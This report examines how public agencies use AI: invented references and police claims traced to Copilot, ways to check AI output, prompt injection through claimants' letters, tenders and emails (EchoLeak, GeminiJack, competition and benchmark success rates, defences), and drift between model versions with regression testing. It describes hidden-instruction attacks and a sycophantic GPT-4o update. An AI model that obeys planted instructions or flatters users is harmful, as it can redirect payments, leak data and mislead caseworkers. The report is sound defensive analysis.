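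The fictitious match cannot have caused the original ban, because the group decided on the ban on 16 October, eight days before the meeting for which the police wrote the report. But the group's chair had said that the group would rely on the report for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". The Home Affairs Committee also found that some key claims about Amsterdam came from Copilot. A police letter of 10 October, sent before the ban, contained questionable claims, including some from an AI search. The police wrote in the letter that "people were thrown into the river" and that the disorder had targeted Muslim communities. In the later report, they blamed Maccabi supporters for throwing people into the river. But Dutch police told inspectors that one person had gone into a canal, and that this was a Maccabi supporter, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group.

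Claims that began with Copilot then spread as senior officers repeated them to the advisory group and the committee. An officer told Cooke's inspectors that the force had based its main messages to the media on the information in the October report. Each repetition gave the claims a more official source, and MPs eventually heard them from a chief constable.

Not all of this was due to AI. The police reported that the Dutch had deployed 5,000 officers, a figure that Guildford later called a "professional assumption". The officer who had spoken to the Dutch police threw away his handwritten notes after turning them into an email. Cooke concluded that the force had exaggerated the Maccabi supporters' part in the violence through confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits existing beliefs. Some of the material never went through the force's intelligence unit, which could have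 validated it.

In August 2026 the IOPC, the police watchdog for England and Wales, announced that a senior officer, a staff member and Guildford, who had by then left the force, might have committed gross misconduct. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. Two other senior officers are under investigation for possible misconduct. The IOPC (2026) stressed that disciplinary proceedings might not follow.

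### Opening every source

A person can find most invented references by trying to open each source or looking it up in a library catalogue. "All it would have taken was one click," said Christian Dietrich, one of the researchers who examined ENISA's reports. At a minute each, checking ENISA's 492 footnotes would have taken about eight hours.

Checking a random sample of references takes less work than checking them all, and it can have a good chance of finding a false one. Six of the 67 references in the South African AI policy were invented, so a random sample of ten had about a 64% chance of including at least one. For the immigration white paper, a random sample of three would have had a 97% chance. Errors were rarer in the ENISA report, where a sample of ten would have had a 42% chance of including one and a sample of 50 would have had a 94% chance. Finding one false reference shows only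 that the document has a problem, so someone then has to check the rest.

Carney's article exists, so opening sources would not have exposed the mismatch with it. Opening sources also can't help check a statement that has no reference. Anyone could have checked the West Ham match against a list of fixtures, but someone had to doubt it first.

After its embarrassing errors, ENISA adopted an AI policy in April 2026 that requires people to verify everything in a public report before publication, including the references and footnotes (ENISA, 2026). The policy still lets staff use AI for editing and proofreading, the kind of work ENISA blamed for the errors, so preventing more of them depends largely on how thoroughly people check.

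### Matching the statement to the passage

To catch an unsupported claim, the checker has to find the source passage and compare it with the statement. Software can do most of the checking for direct quotations by searching the source for the exact words, which immediately exposes an invented court quotation. Paraphrases take far longer to check because they need a reader who understands both texts. A tool can help by giving a page number for every statement, which the Home Office left out when it piloted its asylum summaries.

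Even a perfect match between a statement and its source proves only that the source contains the statement. The report gave a figure of 5,000 officers in Amsterdam. According to the force's own records, Dutch commanders had given a figure of about 2,000, so checking the report against those records would have exposed the error. But the corrected figure would still have been too high, because the commanders told Cooke's inspectors that they had deployed 1,200. They also remembered mentioning 5,000, for a match in Paris.

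Matching a statement to its source fails completely when the source is itself AI text. If the next caseworker compares "fit for part-time work" with the case note it came from, the words will match exactly. Only the doctor's letter would reveal the mistake, and the caseworker has no reason to look for the letter unless the note is marked as AI-drafted.

### Labelling AI-drafted text

A label lets later readers, and any software that can read it, identify a statement that needs checking against an earlier source. Of these checks, only labelling is aimed directly at AI text that has entered the record. In September 2026 the police inspectorate recommended that members of safety advisory groups declare their use of AI tools and always have a person verify the output (*Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate*, Police Professional, 2026). West Midlands Police went further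 and barred AI from similar intelligence work.

Labelling is weak because it relies on people to admit they used AI. Malatsi says using AI to write documents "is only unethical when it's not declared", but UNESCO-backed research cited by iAfrica found that about 58% of South African content creators use generative AI and only 33% consistently disclose it. Some told the researchers they feared seeming less authentic. Officials have more to lose. In Birmingham, declaring Copilot use would have meant admitting to using it without permission. Fewer people will admit to using AI if their agency bans it outright or suspends those who admit to it.

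AI software sometimes leaves a trace in its output by accident. In May 2025 *The Washington Post* found a marker often associated with ChatGPT in the web addresses of some references in a US government report on children's health. The White House blamed "formatting issues". Such traces are unreliable because anyone who notices one can delete it.

A disclosure can also be true but leave out the AI use that matters most. When Deloitte corrected its Australian report, it added a note on the AI that the department had approved for analysing code. In its letter listing the changes, Deloitte mentioned no such note about the AI that had handled the citations. To be useful, a label has to show which passages AI drafted and what it was asked to do. The label also has to stay with the text when someone copies a paragraph into another document, which ordinary word processors don't ensure.

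A false statement, such as a fabricated reference, is still false when it is labelled as AI-generated. To deal with this, some US federal courts require lawyers to certify whether they used AI and to confirm that they have independently verified every citation, TechCentral reports.

### Keeping the prompt, model version and edits

A saved record can show how an error reached the reader, though it does not stop the error from getting there. If West Midlands Police had kept the Copilot search with the report, Guildford could have answered the committee's question on 1 December. Instead, he gave two wrong explanations and took another six weeks to give the right one. Deloitte, which could describe what its staff had given the tools, explained its false citations to the Department of Finance within two weeks of the journalist's enquiry.

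The record has to include the output itself, since running the model again may not reproduce it. It also has to include the model version, so that if one version turns out to misreport doctors' letters, the office can find the other files it summarised. With the edits recorded, an official can tell whether the model wrote "fit for part-time work" or a caseworker shortened a more careful sentence. For AI agents, the office also needs a log of what they did in other systems.

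Under its new policy, ENISA tells staff to keep their prompts "where applicable", for example when the agency will use the results, but the policy does not cover model versions or edits. If a benefits office keeps everything, its records will include the medical and financial details in its prompts, so they need the same protection as the claimant's file.

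## Can text in a document take control of the system that reads it?

The prompts a benefits office saves will contain text from outsiders, because the tool puts claimants' letters into them. An outsider can address some of that text to the model instead of the caseworker. For example, a caseworker reading the letter won't see a line in white type on a white page, but the software that extracts the text will pass it to the model with everything else. If the line is an instruction, the model may follow it.

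Prompt manipulation can be direct or indirect. In a direct attack, the attacker types to the model, as when a visitor to a council's public chatbot tries to make it ignore its instructions. An indirect attacker does not need to use the system, but plants text in something it will later process, such as a letter, an email or a web page. Someone who manipulates a public chatbot gets whatever access that chatbot has, which should be very little, while an indirect attacker gets the access of the official whose tool opened the document.

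Indirect attacks also seem harder to stop. In tests that OpenAI published in August 2026, about 0.05% of direct attacks on its model GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, compared with an average of 3.77% of indirect attacks, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. OpenAI used different attacks for the two tests, so the rates are only roughly comparable.

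### Why the flaw may be permanent

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, one of its technical directors. It is the best-known argument that this flaw may never be fully fixed. SQL is the language programs use to give commands to databases, and SQL injection means slipping such a command into a badly built form.

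Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query, a command with a blank in it. The database treats whatever goes into the blank as a value, so it won't run even a valid command typed into a name box.

A language model has no equivalent of the blank, because the office's instructions and the claimant's letter reach it as one sequence of text. Developers can train a model to give more weight to the office's instructions, or mark the letter as data, but David C argues that these methods add a distinction between instructions and data that the technology itself does not make. In his example, a recruitment tool scores CVs, and a candidate hides a line in one instructing the tool to approve it for interview. He thinks there is a good chance that developers will never prevent such attacks as completely as they can prevent SQL injection. OpenAI also conceded in December 2025 that the problem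 may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

David C suggests treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a trusted program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority for them. For example, a claimant cannot change a payment record, but an AI agent at the benefits office may be able to, and the claimant's letter may get the agent to do it. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check whose request it is carrying out. David C calls language models inherently confusable because they cannot reliably identify whose request they are reading.

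The argument depends on how current models work. It rules out a guarantee that attacks will fail, but it sets no minimum success rate, so developers could in principle push the rate very low. David C worries that organisations will build the flaw into everything before they understand it. People first described SQL injection in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and safer habits became normal only after a decade of breaches.

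### A tender with a hidden instruction

A benefits office has to read what claimants send, and a council has to consider every valid tender and read the responses to its consultations, whereas a company can tell its staff to ignore unsolicited email. Many of the people who send these documents want a particular decision, and some would gain a lot of money from it. They can often find out how the office will judge their document, because governments publish eligibility rules and scoring criteria.

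Officials already use AI to read documents. In a 2025 survey of 51 chief information officers of US states and territories, 82% said employees used generative AI in their daily work, up from 53% a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use*.

Suppose a council invites tenders to maintain its lifts and uses a language model that, at first, can only summarise them. One firm hides an instruction to the model in its tender. If the attack works, the summary praises the firm and leaves out that its insurance certificate is missing. If the council put all the tenders into one prompt, the hidden text could also change how the model describes the firm's rivals. The council might then award the contract to the wrong firm, but an officer would still have to read the summary and score the bids first.

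The council later gives the tender file to an agent that checks invoices against the agreed prices, updates supplier records and approves payments. A hidden instruction in the file could now lead the agent to approve payment for work nobody did, or to change another supplier's bank details. The instruction might be no more likely to succeed than before, but it could do far more damage.

| | Tool that only summarises | Agent that can approve payments |
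|---|---|---|
| What the hidden text can change | The wording of summaries | Supplier records and payments |
| What must happen before any harm | An officer relies on the summary | Nothing more |
| How far the harm can spread | Other tenders in the same prompt | Every account the agent can change |
| Who is likely to notice | An officer or rival bidder who checks the tender | An auditor, or a supplier who did not get paid |
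| How the council can undo it | Score the bids again or rerun the competition | Recover money that may already have left the bank |

For the second case, David C advises assuming the worst and asking what would happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. A council would not give every bidder access to its payment system, so it should not give that access to an agent that reads their bids.

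### EchoLeak and other known flaws

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal an organisation's data by sending one email to an employee who used Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot is an assistant that works inside Outlook, Teams and other office programs, and it can read any email or file that its user can. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, it could retrieve the outsider's email along with internal documents, follow instructions hidden in the email, and send confidential details to the outsider. The employee did not have to click on anything or even open the email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), which takes its title from Aim's name for the flaw, describes it as the first known case in which prompt injection could extract data from an AI product in everyday use.

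Microsoft had anticipated attacks of this kind and had given Copilot a detector for injected instructions and controls to stop it sending data outside, but the researchers got past all of them. They reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers did not have to install anything. Aim and Microsoft made the flaw public on 11 June 2025. There was no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack, but for about four months Microsoft's customers had a serious flaw in their office software and no way of knowing about it.

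Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft also added options to keep Copilot from using external messages in some settings. Excluding those messages again separates outside text from inside text, but it makes the assistant less useful to an office whose work arrives from outside.

In March 2026 the Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit, warned that prompt injection was probably a growing threat to state and local governments. Its report, *Prompt Injections* (2026), cites public reports that attackers were already testing such attacks to steal information and gain access to systems. Help Net Security describes several of the report's examples. In one, called GeminiJack, instructions planted in shared documents or calendar entries could make Google's workplace search tool send data outside the organisation. Google responded by separating two of its products. In another, from July 2025,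 an update to Amazon's coding assistant contained a prompt instructing the AI agent to delete files and cloud data. Amazon issued a patch two days later. A third example, the Morris II worm, used an AI email assistant to copy a malicious prompt into new emails so that it could spread between mailboxes.

Most of these examples are demonstrations, and none is a confirmed theft from a government office. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that such thefts are rare, because the user may notice nothing unusual when an attack succeeds.

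### How often attacks succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI developers and government institutes from the UK and the US. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 models by planting text in emails, web pages, code and other material. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker had to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit that message from its summary. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the model took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final answer.

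Participants succeeded against every model, in 8,648 attempts overall, or about 3.2% of the total. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are probably higher than a real attacker would achieve with a single message, because participants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to cause.

More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored similarly on a hard science test, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the developer's training methods matter more than general ability.

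They also reran some of the successful attacks on other models. The attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. So a bidder with only one chance to submit a tender could first practise on a commercial model, without knowing which model the council uses.

Newer models have become much harder to manipulate on this kind of test. Gray Swan turned attacks from its competitions into a benchmark, and reports the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results of 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, 2.0% for its successor, Opus 5, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But a low score can go out of date even if the model stays the same. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card*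 (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gave 1.0% for that model and 4.8% for Opus 5, more than double the 2.0% reported in July. By then, the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the test set-up had changed.

Current models differ widely in how well they resist these attacks. In Gray Swan's results from December 2026, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Nemotron and Kimi are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An agency would probably choose this type of model if it wanted to keep claimants' files on its own computers or stop a supplier from changing the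 model, but it would then have to supply much of the protection itself.

### What persistence achieves

Developers use adaptive attackers to test how well a model resists someone who studies it and keeps trying, which a benchmark of known attacks can't measure. These attackers are often AI systems that revise their attacks according to what worked. VentureBeat reports that in a February 2026 test of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen, the attack success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. With added safeguards, the rate within 200 attempts was still 57.1%.

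If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would have about an 86% chance of succeeding within ten attempts (1 − 0.822¹⁰) and would almost certainly succeed by the 200th. The measured rate levelled off at 78.6%, so the attempts were not independent. Attacks succeeded quickly in some scenarios but failed in others no matter how often the attacker tried. An average success rate is therefore little help in judging whether a particular task, such as reading tenders, is vulnerable.

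Anthropic's September tests of Fable 5.1 show both the progress and its limits. The attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario in the first two tests and ten in the browser test. In the table, a scenario counts as broken if at least one attempt succeeded.

| What the agent was doing | Scenarios broken without added safeguards | Scenarios broken with added safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Operating a computer through its screen | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
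| Writing code, against a stronger attacker | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Using a web browser | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

The computer-use result is a large improvement on February's, if the two tests were similar. The coding result looks far worse. In February, attackers failed in all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment. By September, a stronger attacker that had trained for longer succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts against the newer Opus 5 running without added safeguards. February's perfect score was probably due in good part to a weak attacker, though the test conditions may also have differed.

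Anthropic regards the coding test as a stress test, not a forecast, because the attacker trained on the same 40 scenarios it then attacked. A real attacker usually doesn't know the target's setup, and each failed attempt raises the risk of getting caught.

All the successful coding attacks on Fable 5.1 in that test succeeded against Opus 4.8, an older model that answers instead when one of Anthropic's filters flags a request as a possible cybersecurity risk. This happened to about 64% of the requests. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, but those may have been easier to resist, since the filter had removed the requests that looked most dangerous. An agency that chooses a model for its resistance to manipulation needs to ask which model will answer its requests.

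The September browser result is the best evidence for optimism. The Decoder reported a similar result for Opus 5 in July, with no successful attacks in 129 scenarios. But the attacks in the browser test came from testing an even older model, Opus 4.7, and did not adapt to the new safeguards. Even if the 110 scenarios were a fair sample of real ones, finding no failures would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.7%.

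Even a very low attack success rate can matter in a large office. Suppose a benefits office receives 100,000 letters a year and 100 of them contain a planted instruction. If each instruction has a 0.1% chance of working, the rate for a single attempt against Fable 5.1 on Gray Swan's benchmark, the office has about a 10% chance of at least one successful attack in the year. At 0.5%, the rate for Opus 4.5 in the competition, the chance is about 39%. At 8.5%, the office should expect eight or nine successful attacks. Whether one success is tolerable depends on what the model can do with its access.

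### Detecting attacks and training models to resist them

The simplest detector looks for known phrases. David C warns against relying on it, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Most modern detectors are AI models that look for text resembling an instruction. In Anthropic's stronger coding test, a detector that inspected incoming material cut the share of successful attempts from 56.87% to 12.80%. But as the table shows, it protected only two of the 40 scenarios against an attacker with 200 attempts.

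Detection is much more useful if someone acts on the alerts. An attacker who needs dozens of attempts will set off many alerts before succeeding, so the council could suspend the agent after the first few. David C recommends logging failed actions as well, because attackers usually have to refine their methods. Suspending the agent would not help against a bidder who had perfected the attack elsewhere and needed only one attempt.

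Letters to a benefits office are also hard for a detector to screen, because people write them to ask the office to do things. A claimant may properly ask it to disregard an earlier letter or treat a claim as urgent. A detector strict enough to catch attacks that read like ordinary requests could also hold up these letters. The EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's detector partly because its author had worded it as normal business correspondence. An agency should test a detector on its own post before using it, and count the genuine letters it blocks as well as the attacks it misses.

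Developers can train the model itself to resist attacks by showing it many examples and rewarding it for continuing with the user's task. This probably explains much of the improvement between model generations, but more examples do not always help. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection may repeat the same attack many times in different words, so an agency should not be impressed by the number of attacks a supplier has trained on.

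Developers can also separate untrusted text by putting markers around it and telling the model to treat everything between them as information only. David C cites Microsoft research that found this makes attacks harder. An agency can easily do this in its own prompts. But the markers are text in the same sequence, and the model can still follow an instruction between them.

### Restricting what the system can do

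Restricting an agent's permissions limits the damage when an attack succeeds, whereas the other defences make success less likely. An agent without access to the payment system cannot make a payment, however cleverly worded the hidden instruction. The restriction has to be enforced by conventional software outside the model, because an attacker can try to override a restriction written into the prompt.

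David C recommends a rule that came out of an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model is processing someone's text, it should have no more privileges than that person. A bidder cannot approve payments, so an agent reading a tender should not be able to approve them. Applying the rule takes some care, because agents can easily end up with more access than their task needs, even without an attack.

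Dziemian and colleagues also call for designs that keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that decides what to do. At the benefits office, a model with no tools could read the claimant's letter and fill in a form with fixed fields, such as the employer's name and weekly hours worked. Conventional software would check that the hours were a number between 0 and 168 and that the employer was on a register. A separate agent would then receive only the checked fields, not the letter, and use them to update the record.

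A hidden instruction could still make the first model enter the wrong number of hours. That would be much like a claimant writing a false number on a paper form, which the office already knows how to check against tax records. The instruction could not make the second agent open another claimant's file. The drawback is that a numeric field can't hold a claimant's explanation of why the hours vary from week to week, so a caseworker would have to read it.

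The Center for Internet Security also recommends human approval before an AI system takes actions that involve sensitive data, according to Help Net Security. The approver needs to see the action itself, not the agent's description of it, because a manipulated agent may describe it falsely. For a payment, this means seeing the payee, account number and amount taken directly from the payment system.

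David C says that if an agency cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not be a good use for a language model. The council could still use one to read invoices and suggest which contract each belongs to. Conventional software would then make the payments and refuse any that did not match an approved order.

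## Does the model that was approved stay the same?

When the benefits office approves an AI tool, it approves a particular model together with its instructions, filters, documents and settings. Any of these can change the next day. The tool may look the same to caseworkers, so they can keep relying on test results that no longer apply.

### Six causes of drift

Suppose the office approves its tool in January and notices in September that the recommendations have got worse. The supplier may have updated the model or replaced it with a newer one.

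The supplier may also have left the model alone and changed something around it. Commercial services usually put hidden instructions, called a system prompt, ahead of the user's text. They may also filter requests and answers, and route each request to one of several models. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) points out that many changes happen in these outer layers, although governance rules mostly concern the model itself. A system prompt can greatly affect a model's answers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that three times in 2025, users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. Grok's developer blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third.

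The other four causes are outside the supplier's control. Someone may have loaded a new edition of the benefits manual without removing the old one, so the tool sometimes retrieves a repealed rule. Parliament may have raised the earnings limit in April, after the model's training ended. The claims may have changed, for example because a factory closed and hundreds of people applied with redundancy pay, which few test cases included. Or staff may have reworded their prompts, perhaps adding "be brief", or begun using the tool for claims that nobody had tested it on.

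| Cause | Does a fixed model version prevent it? | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier updates or retires the model | Updates yes, retirement no | Model version in the saved records |
| Hidden instructions or filters change | Only if the supplier fixes those too | Supplier's change notices |
| Document store changes | No | The store's own history |
| Law or policy changes | No | Dates of legal changes |
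| Cases change | No | Recent claims compared with the test cases |
| Staff change their prompts | No, but the office can lock the prompt | Saved prompts |

### What a fixed version costs

A supplier's name for a model is often an alias, which the supplier can point to a newer version at any time. The alias "deepseek-chat", for example, pointed to a succession of models over 19 months. A snapshot is one particular version with its own identifier, such as a date or number. Abraham and Bucknall checked nine suppliers and found that all of them had snapshots, but only five documented how a customer could keep using one. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request was the one described in its safety report.

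Even a snapshot can behave differently if the company running it changes its software or makes a mistake. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites three faults that Anthropic reported in August 2025. One sent up to 16% of requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to the wrong place, and customers could see no change in the service's interface.

Chauvin and colleagues looked for unannounced changes by sending the single letter "x" to 189 AI services every hour for more than four months. Some services report the probabilities the model assigns to possible next pieces of text. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers looked for lasting jumps well beyond the usual variation. They found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per service per year, but none in the 19 OpenAI services. Nearly all the changes affected open-weight models hosted by other companies.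 Two hosts said they could not share details, and one of them, Nebius, added that it made changes regularly. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, and a jump does not mean that the answers got worse. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, it costs about 14 cents a year per service, which is cheap enough to use as an alarm, but fewer than a quarter of the services on one large marketplace reported the probabilities it needs.

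Fixing the version is still worth doing, since it removes the largest source of unplanned change. But the model's knowledge of the law goes out of date, and the office misses improvements, including the large recent gains in resistance to prompt manipulation. Unless the office runs its own copy, it will also lose the version when the supplier retires it, on a date that can depend on where the agency bought it. Anthropic stopped offering Claude 3 Haiku directly on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's cloud service listed it until 10 September. An office that has stayed on one version for two years may then have to move forward several versions at once.

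### What updates have changed

In the best-known early study of drift, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They asked each version whether 1,000 numbers were prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The prompt told the models to work step by step, but the June version of GPT-4 skipped the steps and answered that almost every number was composite. Because half of the numbers were composite, its accuracy was about 50%. GPT-4 improved on other tasks, such as questions that required several pieces of knowledge.

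Those models are obsolete, but a prompt written for one version can still fail on the next. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compared successive models' grades with people's on how relevant a passage was to a question, from 0 to 3. A retrieval tool makes a similar judgement when it chooses a page of the benefits manual. With a simple prompt, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement with people from 55.8% to 35.6% on one set of questions and from 60.3% to 38.7% on another. With a more structured prompt, the same update improved agreement slightly on one set and clearly on the other.

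With the simple prompt, that update turned 28.0% of grades from right to wrong. The figure fits as a share of all grades, which means that the newer model got wrong nearly half of the grades the older model had got right. It cannot be a share of the older model's correct grades, as Yu and colleagues describe it, because that would lower accuracy by at most 17 points, and accuracy fell by at least 20. Smaller updates did less damage. Moving from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash turned 2.3% of grades from right to wrong. Repeated runs of the Gemini Flash models gave almost the same accuracy each time, so random variation does not explain the differences between versions.

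Updates can also introduce errors while improving average performance. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) use the term "negative flip" for a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. They looked for a sign that would predict these flips, such as low confidence in the new answer. The best sign depended on the task, and none was best for every update. They tested small, open-weight models, and many of the signs came from internal numbers that commercial suppliers do not reveal. An office therefore cannot count on finding the affected claims by checking only those where the model's confidence is low.

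A supplier's own tests can miss a serious change. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated test results had generally looked good, and a small group of users had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the launch. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. On 27 April it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

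A sycophantic model in a benefits office might agree with whatever the caseworker already suspects about a claimant. Neutral test questions would not reveal this, so some test prompts need to include a caseworker's opinion that is right in some cases and wrong in others.

A model can also improve greatly while keeping the same name. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested "gpt-5-chat-latest" in October 2025 with a simulated user who was developing delusions or conspiracy theories. In another project's August results on the same 14 opening prompts, harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, had outweighed helpful ones by about ten to one. By October the balance had roughly reversed. GPT-4o's results were about the same in both months, so a difference between the two test set-ups is less likely to have caused the reversal.

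Kirgis and colleagues also found that GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API, the interface developers use, than on the ChatGPT website, although OpenAI presents the two as closely matched. If the office tests a model through the API but caseworkers use the website, the test results may not apply.

### Replacing Claude in US agencies

US agencies had to replace a family of models at short notice in 2026. At the end of February, President Trump ordered them to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave some six months to phase it out, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*. Anthropic had refused to remove limits on how the military could use its Claude models, saying it wanted to prevent their use in mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of Health and Human Services disabled Claude, which it had given to all its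 staff only the previous December.

The State Department moved StateChat, an internal chatbot that thousands of staff use to summarise, draft and translate, to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 "for now", according to a memo quoted in The Hans India's *US Agencies Drop Anthropic, Shift AI Systems to OpenAI*. The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup* describes GPT-4.1 as outdated, so the department probably accepted a weaker model to switch quickly. It could switch quickly because StateChat already worked with several models. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* reports that the Treasury said its roughly 100 engineers who used Anthropic's coding tools had moved to alternatives easily, but that it was unclear whether two NASA chatbots had a replacement model.

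News reports about these civilian agencies mention no tests comparing the old and new models on the agencies' own work. Some agencies may have run tests without publishing them, but the State Department switched within days, which left little time for thorough testing.

The Pentagon's switch was slower. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported that one contractor expected recertification of systems that ran on Claude to take months, and that another contractor's chief executive said certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Staff did some of Claude's former work by hand in Excel. In June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). By 11 September it was poised to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by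 October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Certification for a military network mainly covers security, so it does not show whether a replacement model summarises or advises as accurately as Claude did.

A second sudden withdrawal came in June, when Anthropic said it would disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all customers after the US government imposed export controls on them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). Despite the February order, Anthropic was still offering Claude to federal agencies in September, when it extended the offer until 31 October (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). Agencies may have to test a model they once removed before they can use it again.

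### Testing an update on 400 cases

The usual way to check an update is a regression test, which runs the old and new versions on the same fixed set of cases. In a made-up example, the benefits office has 400 closed claims, and experienced staff have agreed on whether each claimant qualifies. The old version gets 380 right (95%) and the new one 368 (92%).

One way to judge this fall is to treat the results as two separate samples, as if each version had received its own 400 claims. The combined accuracy is 748 out of 800, or 93.5%. If both versions were really that accurate, the gap between two samples of this size would typically vary by about

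√(0.935 × 0.065 × 2/400) ≈ 0.0174, or 1.74 percentage points.

This is the standard error. Dividing the observed 3-point gap by it gives z ≈ 1.7, below the conventional threshold of 1.96, which chance alone would reach about 5% of the time. Chance alone would produce a gap of 3 points or more about 9% of the time, so on this test the fall may not be real.

A larger sample would help. For an 80% chance (known as 80% power) of detecting a true fall from 95% to 92%, the office would need about

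(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.92 × 0.08) / 0.03² ≈ 1,055

claims for each version. The 1.96 sets the standard of evidence and the 0.84 sets the power. Few offices have that many closed claims with agreed answers.

However, the two versions did not receive separate samples. They received the same 400 claims, and the office can compare them claim by claim.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
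|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 366 | 14 |
| Old version wrong | 2 | 18 |

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, ignores the 384 claims where both versions were right or both were wrong. It uses only the 16 that changed. If the two versions were equally accurate, each of those would be as likely to change for the better as for the worse, like the toss of a coin. The formula divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of their total:

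z = (14 − 2) / √(14 + 2) = 3.0

Sixteen coin tosses would split 14 to 2 or more unevenly only about 0.4% of the time, so the office has good evidence that the new version is worse. The drop is probably between 1 and 5 points.

Pairing works well here because the versions agree on most claims. The fall from 95% to 92% could not have come from 42 claims becoming wrong and 30 becoming right, because the old version was wrong on fewer than 30 claims. But a less accurate pair of models could show the same 3-point fall with those 72 changes, and z would be only 1.4. The office would then have weak evidence that accuracy fell, but strong reason to look at the 72 claims whose results changed.

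*RADE* (2026) proposes reporting this share of changed outcomes separately from accuracy:

D = Pr[old outcome ≠ new outcome]

In the office's test, D is 16/400, or 4%. The office can also calculate D on new claims before anyone knows the right answers. But D doesn't count changes that leave the outcome the same, such as a summary that no longer mentions the hospital letter, so people still have to mark the content.

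### Why one run is not enough

The office also needs to know how much the old version's results vary without an update. Suppose 20 of the 400 claims are close cases, each of which it gets right in 70% of runs. The chance that two runs give different results on one of these claims is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%, so on average about eight claims will change between two runs of the same version.

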